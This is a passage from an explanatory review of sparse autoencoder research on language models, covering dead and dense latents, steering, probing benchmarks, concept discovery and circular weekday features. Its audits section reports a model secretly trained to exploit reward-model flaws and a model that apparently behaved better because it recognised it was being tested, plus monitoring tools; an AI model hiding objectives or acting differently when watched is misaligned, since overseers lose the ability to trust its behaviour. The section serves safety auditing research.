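Different error figures are hard to compare. Shi and colleagues warn that the literature uses "dark matter" for several different quantities. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, while the GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show which is better. The two measures can even move in opposite directions, as in a setting described in a research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), where explained variance rose with the size of the language model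 while the SAE preserved less of the model's behaviour.

### How many latents are dead

Reconstruction error measures what a dictionary fails to represent, but some of the dictionary's latents may also be unused. Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both called a latent dead if it didn't fire in 10 million tokens. The table shows how many dead latents they found. The live counts are calculated from the other two columns.

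| Language model | Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | About 15 million |

The widest Claude dictionary is 32 times as large as the narrowest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. About 22 million of its latents were dead, yet it had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs that the model could name. Claude probably has features for the other boroughs too, which suggests that the SAE had not run out of features to learn.

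### Why latents die

A latent that doesn't fire has no effect on the reconstruction, so training to reduce the reconstruction error doesn't improve it. Once a latent no longer fires on any input, it usually stays dead.

An L1 penalty can kill latents early in training because it pushes down the activity of every latent, including those that haven't yet learned a useful direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gave this explanation for a large group of almost silent latents in the widest dictionaries of *Towards Monosemanticity*. Their decoder directions looked random, so the researchers concluded that these latents had never come to represent anything, although their nearly identical encoder directions might suggest a shared meaning.

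Latents can also be dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on several kinds of network. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins. They traced the difference to the average activation vector μ. The input to a latent with encoder direction w splits into a constant and a part that varies:

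w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. If a latent has a weight of −0.01 on the large entry, that entry contributes about −10, and variation in the other entries will practically never bring the total above zero. If the weight is +0.01, the entry contributes about +10 and the latent fires on every input.

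Simon and colleagues summarise the problem in one number, γ, the length of the average vector divided by the overall size of the variation around it. For a ReLU SAE checked on 100,000 inputs, the expected share of latents that are dead at the start is

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is close to zero at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and about 39% at γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. It can't exceed 50%, because about half of all random directions point towards the average. A TopK SAE can do much worse, since the latents best aligned with the average win every contest for the k places. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the initial death rate from ReLU and 0.89 with the rate from TopK.

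### How to prevent dead latents

If the average activation causes the problem, subtracting it before training should help. On AlphaFold3, this cut the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5%. On ESM3, another protein model, it cut the share from 83% to nearly zero, and the resulting SAE found more biological concepts than one four times as wide that was trained without the subtraction.

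Researchers have also tried to revive dead latents during training. After resampling, they developed methods that change the loss. Most TopK SAEs have an extra loss term that trains dead latents on the error left by the live ones. Gao and colleagues' version, AuxK, uses a few hundred dead latents at a time and typically has a weight of 1/32.

Gao and colleagues also initialized each latent's encoder and decoder to point in the same direction. In their experiments without such measures, up to 90% of latents died. AuxK works less well when the average activation is very large, because it does little for latents whose input is always negative. These latents recover only as the SAE's bias gradually approaches the average activation. In Simon and colleagues' hardest cases, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps.

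More recent methods try to prevent latents from dying. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead latents in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, and almost none with its own training method, which uses no resampling or extra loss term. The share of dead latents depends heavily on how researchers prepare the data and train the SAE.

### Why the live count isn't the number of features

Dead latents are another reason not to treat a dictionary's width as the number of features in the network. Counting only the live latents doesn't solve the problem, because that count depends on the definition of "dead". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, suggests a cut-off of 0.01% of inputs as an example. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 is dead by that standard, but Gao and colleagues would count it as live because it would fire about 100 times in 10 million tokens. In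 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests, some latents they had counted as dead still fired occasionally.

Even with a perfect definition, the number of live latents could differ from the number of features. In the earlier example with two independent features and an invented latent for the pair, all three latents are live but only two features exist. A feature without a latent, meanwhile, isn't counted at all. AuxK trains idle latents to fit the remaining error, so it raises the live count whether or not that error consists of features.

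### Dense latents as a possible artefact

Some latents have the opposite problem and fire very often. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60, the average latent fires on about 0.4% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and some researchers have added penalties to the loss to get rid of them.

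Training may create dense latents. In 2024, Anthropic tried replacing the L1 penalty with one that puts less pressure on strong activations. The new SAEs had a better balance of L0 and loss recovered, but they were much harder to interpret and had many more latents that fired very often. Simon and colleagues' calculation suggests another cause, since a latent that happens to point towards a large average activation starts out firing on every input.

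### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found its dense latents. They then removed the subspace spanned by these latents' directions, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding those directions, from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the first, though it should have had about as many if training produced them regardless of the data.

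As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents from the original activations and trained a third SAE, which still learned many dense latents. The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levelled off early in training and didn't fall afterwards, so dense latents aren't just a sign that training stopped too soon.

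This is good evidence that something in the activations gives rise to dense latents. But the control matched only the number of latents removed, not the amount of variance, and latents that fire often probably account for more variance than ordinary ones. A stricter control would remove a subspace with the same variance but no dense latents. The experiment also tests the subspace as a whole, so it can't show that each dense latent matches one feature.

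### What dense latents do

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, and most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. This makes sense if each pair represents a quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent's value can't go below zero, so one latent would represent the positive values and its partner the negative ones. Two latents may therefore represent a single quantity, which is another reason not to equate latents with features.

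Sun and colleagues also looked for the roles that dense latents play in Gemma 2 2B, and found six kinds.

| What the latents follow | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Position in a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with the distance from its start |
| The current topic of a particular text | Strengthening a latent's direction changes what the model writes about |
| How uncertain the next token is | Removing some of these directions changes how spread out the predictions are |
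| The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens a latent most promotes or suppresses share a letter |
| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts fairly well when the latent fires |
| The direction in which activations vary most | The latent's direction is close to it |

It makes sense that several of these latents are dense, because every token has a position in its sentence and the model always has some uncertainty about what comes next. The position latents also seem to track more than punctuation. When the researchers inserted extra line breaks into a text, latents that track the start of a paragraph did not respond to them.

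The topic latents are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that each latent has one meaning. A pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues made the model continue texts while strengthening one direction or the other, then asked a language model to judge which latent's example passages each continuation resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judge was undecided in at most 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. These latents affect what the model writes, but their meaning appears to depend on the context, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they represent some general property nobody has managed to describe.

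Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even where the network does have dense features, the latents may not match them one to one. When two features always occur together, as any two features active on every token do, the data determine the plane they span but not their directions within it.

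Dense latents therefore give more reason to doubt that all features are sparse than to doubt that the latents represent something real. An SAE has to use latents that fire all the time to represent position or uncertainty, so an added penalty on such latents would make the SAE less likely to represent something the network uses. Engels et al. and Sun et al. both suggest giving future SAEs a separate dense part, so that the sparse dictionary would no longer have to represent everything in the activations.

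## Steering, probing and auditing with latents

In the best-known demonstration of sparse autoencoders, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours in May 2024 to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet whose Golden Gate Bridge latent was held at a high value in every conversation. When someone asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When Templeton and colleagues asked the altered model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Researchers call this steering. It persuades people because researchers label the latent from the texts that activate it, and turning it up then changes the model's answers in a way that fits the label.

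### What turning up a latent tests

To steer with latent f, researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer and split the activation into the reconstruction x̂ and the error e = x − x̂. They change the latent's amount from z_f to a chosen value α, add the error back, and let the model continue from the result:

x′ = x̂ + (α − z_f) d_f + e = x + (α − z_f) d_f

Steering adds a multiple of one latent's direction to the activation, and all the other latents cancel out. The model's answers would therefore be the same if the rest of the 34 million latents were meaningless. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge latent's value, α, to ten times the highest they had observed.

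The result is causal evidence that later layers respond to this direction in a way that fits the label. But steering this strongly shows how the network can use the direction, which may differ from how it uses it in ordinary text. Removing a latent from ordinary text, as Bricken and colleagues did with their Arabic-script latent, is a better test of ordinary use.

Steering also doesn't show that the direction is a basic unit. Suppose the network has one feature for bridges and another for San Francisco, with perpendicular directions, and the latent points halfway between them. Adding 10 units along the latent then adds about 7 units of each feature. The output would be about a bridge in San Francisco, and we couldn't tell from it whether one feature or two had caused it.

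Other directions can have the same effect. For small changes, the score of an output word such as "bridge" rises by s(g · d), where s is the size of the push, d is its direction and g is the direction that raises the score fastest. A direction with a cosine of 0.6 to g therefore raises the score as much as g itself if the push is two thirds stronger. In practice, Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with nearly random directions scored as well on editing as fully trained ones.

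The label can be wrong too, because what a unit does to the output can differ from what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. Latents can have the same problem. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, scored latents separately for how well they capture a pattern in the input and how clearly they affect the output, and found that few score high on both.

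### Detecting known concepts

If a latent matches a feature exactly, it should detect that feature well, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Choosing one latent out of 16,384 takes only 14 bits of information, so a few dozen examples might be enough, whereas an ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights to fit.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 classification datasets and made the task harder with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. They compared a toolkit of logistic regression and other standard classifiers trained on the model's activations with one that also included classifiers trained on SAE latents. The classifiers trained on latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to the toolkit did not consistently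 improve its results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in March 2025. It trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and also tested them on requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, a kind absent from the training data. A linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and disguised requests. A single latent could not fit the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the disguised requests. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on these requests than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recounts that the team had instead predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable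 latents would cope better with new kinds of data.

Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, takes the negative results on probing as a sign that SAEs may not capture a language model's true ontology. The results are evidence against these SAEs having an exact latent for each of these concepts, because an exact latent would be hard to beat. They are weaker evidence about whether the network has true features, since probes also beat latents on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, where true features exist by construction. A concept such as harmful intent may also be a combination of many of the network's features, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single latent for it.

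### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared latents with simpler methods on detection and steering. For each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the researchers took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples for each concept. Some test examples used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that react only to the word.

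The detection score is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher value than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model judged each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Each of these ratings was 0, 1 or 2, and their harmonic mean was the answer's score:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

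A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
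| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

Difference in means simply subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat the latents on both tasks. Prompting means asking the model in words to include the concept. The Golden Gate demonstration did not include a comparison with prompting.

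Each answer scores either 0 or between 1 and 2, so an average of 0.165 means that between 8% and 17% of the answers steered with a latent had no zero among their three ratings. For prompting, the range is 45% to 89%. A memorable demonstration with one latent is little evidence of how often steering works with others.

Choosing latents by their performance on the training examples instead of by their labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionary often contained a better detector than the latent with the matching label, though even the better detector only equalled a classifier that counts words. Wu and colleagues attribute the latents' poor performance at least partly to the automatically generated labels, which tend to describe single words instead of abstract ideas.

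The linear probe is among the best detectors and worse at steering than either kind of latent. A small example shows how that can happen. Let feature 1 have the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 the overlapping direction (0.6, 0.8). A probe that detects feature 1 without reacting to feature 2 has to be perpendicular to feature 2, so it points along (0.8, −0.6). But

(0.8, −0.6) = 1.25 × (1, 0) − 0.75 × (0.6, 0.8)

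Adding the probe's direction to the activation therefore adds feature 1 but also subtracts a good deal of feature 2. An SAE avoids this conflict in principle, because its encoder detects the feature and its decoder supplies the direction for steering. The example also shows that a direction can belong to a feature even if it scores poorly on one of the two tasks.

### Better labels, better steering

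Several researchers replied that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that discarding latents with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, which brought it close to supervised methods. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a latent's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the latents' labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their own questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from these forums, measured the share of each post's tokens on which each latent fired, and found the tag that each latent's share predicted best. After discarding rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, they steered with the 50 best pairs of latent and tag under AxBench's rules.

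Steering with labels from several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA averaged 0.59 on this model and the latents averaged 0.17. It still scored below prompting. Steering with 100 random latents and the original labels scored roughly as low as the latents had in AxBench, so the labels and the choice of latents account for much of the difference.

The comparison with LoRA is less favourable to the latents than it looks, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts and the latents on simpler ones. Prompting improved with the simpler concepts, and LoRA might have too. The 50 best pairs from a dictionary of 131,000 latents are also a small and favourable sample.

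They also found that leaving out the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so latents chosen almost entirely by what activates them also tended to produce the matching topic. This finding matters more for the claim about true features, but it supports only the first part of that claim, that latents are real, and only for well-chosen latents with common topics. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They recommend it to researchers as a way to check labels, and consider it less useful in products.

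### Discovering unknown concepts

All these comparisons start from a concept that someone has already named. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong use for SAEs. The group includes all three researchers who later proposed the theory of atomic features. When a concept is known, people can collect examples and train a probe or steering direction specifically for it, and an SAE trained for reconstruction has little chance of doing better. AxBench's supervised methods can't be used to find unknown concepts because there are no examples to train on, and Wu and colleagues agree that these methods need the concepts in advance.

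*HypotheSAEs* (2025), by an overlapping group, puts this into practice. The method trains an SAE on embeddings of texts, such as news headlines, and selects the latents that best predict an outcome, such as clicks. A language model then describes each selected latent, and the researchers test whether the description predicts clicks for new headlines. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods.

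The final check doesn't use the SAE. If headlines that fit a description get more clicks, the finding holds even if the latent behind it was a compound, missed a fifth of its cases or would not have appeared with another random seed. For discovery, an SAE needs to suggest good hypotheses often enough to be worth the trouble, and it can do that even if its dictionary isn't the network's list of features.

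Engels describes how an SAE-based method led to the discovery that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and use these circles in calculations. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single latent can match it. This counts against the simplest picture of what SAEs find, in which each feature matches a single latent.

A dictionary could also list a network's true features and still be of little use. Even a complete list of real, indivisible features would contain a great many for punctuation and grammar, and somebody would have to find the relevant ones. Results on practical tasks therefore neither prove nor refute the claim that latents are true features.

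The discovery argument also has a limit. An SAE can suggest that a network represents something, but a missing latent is weak evidence that it doesn't, as with the missing London boroughs. An auditor who looks for a deception latent and finds none has learned very little about whether the model represents deception.

### Audits

Safety auditors often don't know in advance what to look for, so this use of SAEs suits their work. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) staged an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They secretly trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even by exploiting flaws in the grading, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches through the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.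 The successful teams had the training data as well as the SAE, so their success can't be credited to SAEs alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was audited in 2025, before its release. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to the model's system card, a report that Anthropic publishes with each release, researchers compared the activity of SAE latents on such tests early and late in training. Latents for fake or suspicious content were among those whose activity had grown most. This suggested that the rate may have fallen because the model had become better at recognising tests, rather than because its behaviour had improved.

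The researchers then subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. Google DeepMind, an outside observer, reports that the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and that SAEs did not beat it. SAEs thus helped researchers notice the problem, but a simpler method was better for acting on it, much as Peng and Movva's group would predict. The 8% figure needs some care because subtracting any direction can have side effects, which Google DeepMind names as a central difficulty of such experiments.

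By 2026, this had become a routine, which Anthropic described in a June update. Researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, look for the relevant latents, and use them to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour came about. For Claude Opus 4.6, they used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents. The update lists two practical obstacles. Many latents concern syntax or particular words and have nothing to do with safety, and there are far too many activations to read. If 60 latents are active on each token, a 500-token answer has 30,000 activations.

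The update's remedy is to average the activations over each turn of the conversation and train the SAE on these averages, so that each turn has only as many active latents as each token had before. In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a latent for wrong answers to number puzzles.

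A language model compared the two kinds of description and chose the turn-averaged one as the better complete account of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with the ordinary latents and 74% of the time with the turn-averaged ones. Neither dictionary is better for every purpose, which is a problem only if you expect one of them to be the definitive list of the network's features.

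### The laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of its SAE research in March 2025, after its negative results on probing. In December it gave up the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. Under what it calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a task that matters for safety, try the simplest methods first, and judge progress by results on that task. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, because it did not know how a lower error related to what SAEs could do. It still called SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

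In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that does without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training objective is again a reconstruction error:

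L = average of ‖h − R(t)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues want an alternative to SAEs because a fixed list of latents has unpredictable gaps and someone still has to interpret each latent. They describe each activation in text, then rebuild the activation from that text. The descriptions preserve 60 to 80% of the variance.

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to investigate why an early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions suggested that the model was persistently treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

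These descriptions can contain false statements, for example that a text mentions a particular king when it only mentions his dynasty. The loss rewards text from which the second model can rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is correct. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other means, as they did with the training data.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 3, 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing networks into interpretable components. It now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Meanwhile, newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs reveal less, and the company needs to investigate real cases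 of misbehaviour. Tools that translate activations into text now underlie some of Anthropic's monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

These decisions are about where to spend researchers' time. A laboratory could make the same choice because it believed that SAEs find a network's true features too slowly to help, or because it believed that there are no such features.

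Some researchers are returning to single neurons, the units that SAEs were meant to replace. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron that fires for many unrelated things may therefore still do one thing at a time, which weakens one of the original reasons for looking beyond neurons.

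## Whether a network has one set of features to find

Latents, neurons and written descriptions are competing units for describing a network. Calling any of them the network's "true features" assumes that the network has one set of features. This assumption combines three claims that researchers can test separately: that features are directions, that there is one basic set of them, and that the network computes with that set. For example, a network might have a direction for each day of the week without using those directions to work out which day comes three days after Friday.

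### Days and months arranged in circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one direction. Any two features span a plane, so they needed a rule for when a plane holds a single feature. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A town's latitude and longitude would be reducible because they vary independently, and a dog's breed would be reducible because no dog has two breeds.

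Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for irreducible features. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most. In GPT-2, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and the plots for two others showed the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. The researchers don't know why they found so few other groups with a clear meaning.

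An SAE has to build a circle out of single directions. Three latents are enough to reconstruct every point on it if two can fire together, but the sparsity penalty discourages that. Engels and colleagues therefore expect an SAE to learn many latents with similar directions instead. Suppose every point on a circle of radius 1 is equally likely and only one latent may fire at a time. At an angle φ from the nearest latent, the squared error is sin²φ. With m evenly spaced latents, the average error is

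1/2 − (m/4π) sin(2π/m)

| Latents on the circle | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 |
| 7 | 0.064 |
| 12 | 0.023 |
| 24 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.0003 |

When activations are spread evenly around a circle, each doubling of the number of latents cuts the reconstruction error to roughly a quarter, so there is no right number of latents. Rotating all the latents by the same angle also leaves the error unchanged. But if the activations occupy only seven points on the circle, seven latents reconstruct them exactly, and adding an eighth doesn't improve the reconstruction.

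To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a network can arrange the days in a circle without being able to do arithmetic with the days.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a map from the activation at the word "Monday" to a position on a circle. They then changed the position to that of another day, such as Thursday, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the model towards the answer for Thursday almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The position on the circle is therefore enough to determine which day the model starts from.

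The plane the researchers found by grouping latents worked nearly as well as the fitted plane at the same layer of Mistral. It also worked two layers earlier, where a circle fitted at the original layer had almost no effect. The SAE had thus found something the model uses, but the evidence for it came from a group of latents.

Engels later described the circles as refuting the one-dimensional version of the linear representation hypothesis. The circles are compatible with a looser version, in which each feature has its own small subspace and an activation is the sum of a few features.

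### What the model does with the circle

The intervention doesn't show how the model adds two days to Monday. The model might rotate the position two sevenths of the way around the circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different method in Llama 3.1 8B. Asked for the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

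They tested this by copying part of the model's activation from one prompt to another. When they copied it from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, these transfers produced the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and they never produced a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, made the model answer February.

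Most of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping those 28 and setting the layer's other neurons to zero left accuracy at 86%. The neurons use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 has the same position as 4. The circle of months is present at the word "August", but at the position where the model gives its answer, the circle appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

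This is compatible with the earlier intervention, because replacing the starting day or month changes one of the numbers the model adds. But it is evidence against the idea that a shape in the activations reveals the calculation. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may calculate differently.

The circle may not be continuous either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that positions between the days represent times of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size.

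They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation at "Wednesday" halfway towards the next day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. When they instead pushed the activation by the same amount along a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, the predicted hour changed by one to two hours.

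Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved activations towards the centre along the line for one of the two days, so the space between two days did not represent uncertainty about which day was meant. In nearly 33,000 excerpts from web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven days.

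Gupta and colleagues also moved activations steadily around the circle in layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The same movement in layer 28 had smoother effects, so smooth changes near the output are weak evidence of a continuous representation. The step-like changes from layer 2 are not conclusive either, because part of the pattern comes from the scores of the weekday names. Days are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to colours or temperatures.

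If the model has seven separate states for the days of the week, seven latents could describe them without loss. The same activations also fit a single two-dimensional feature with seven values, which makes the order of the days explicit.

### Feature manifolds and the geometry of each SAE design

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about manifolds, meaning curved lines or surfaces with few dimensions. They found such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for colours, temperatures, ages and other concepts. They model an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds, with a single direction as the simplest case.

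An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. A small, fixed group of latents can span the space that contains the manifold, with their activations changing from point to point. Or each latent can cover one patch of the manifold, as in the table of latents on a circle. Bhalla and colleagues call the second method tiling.

They trained SAEs on synthetic mixtures of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. Compact groups of latents appeared only in a narrow range of L0. The SAE broke manifolds into pieces below that range and used many redundant latents above it. On Llama, five SAE designs produced a mixture of tiling and redundancy, and reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

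The designs also divided the space around the weekday circle differently. TopK SAEs divided it by angle, while ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty used straight boundaries. A ReLU latent fires when w · x + c is above zero, so its boundary is flat. A TopK latent fires only when it scores higher than most other latents. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling the activation vector doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the choice of latents depends only on the vector's direction. Such an SAE can't have one latent for weak cases and another for strong cases along the same direction, but a ReLU SAE can have a latent that fires only for strong ones. Two SAEs can therefore learn different latents from the same activations because their encoders allow different boundaries.

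Bhalla and colleagues looked for manifolds by finding latents that fire together, or exclude each other, more often than their individual frequencies would explain. This separated latents for colours, days and temperatures better than comparing the latents' directions did. It also found a group of latents for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. They consider the method a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing and blur the groups.

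They suggest that manifolds could explain why training runs with different seeds disagree, since one surface can be tiled in many equally good ways. But a single circle wouldn't produce much disagreement by the usual measure. If each run places at least four evenly spaced latents on the circle, every latent is within 45 degrees of a latent from any other run. The cosine similarity between their decoder directions is then at least 0.7, the usual threshold for a match. Surfaces that extend over more dimensions leave more room for disagreement.

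### Cammarata's challenge to superposition

All these studies start from learned directions or fitted shapes. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had abandoned the network's own neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped find some of the image-model examples that had made superposition convincing. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

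One of those examples comes from Inception v1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to be spread across neurons for dogs, and took this as a sign that the network was storing the car in spare capacity for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata also argues that the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars simply responds to a V shape they share.

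Cammarata also retrained Inception v1. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had several neurons for specific kinds.

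If superposition had caused the confusion in the last layer, the confusion should persist in a network of the same size, so this is good evidence against that explanation for Inception v1. The change from coarse to specific neurons is less helpful to anyone looking for one basic set of features, because it suggests that what counts as a basic feature depends on the network's capacity. This change resembles feature splitting, except that it occurs in the network itself.

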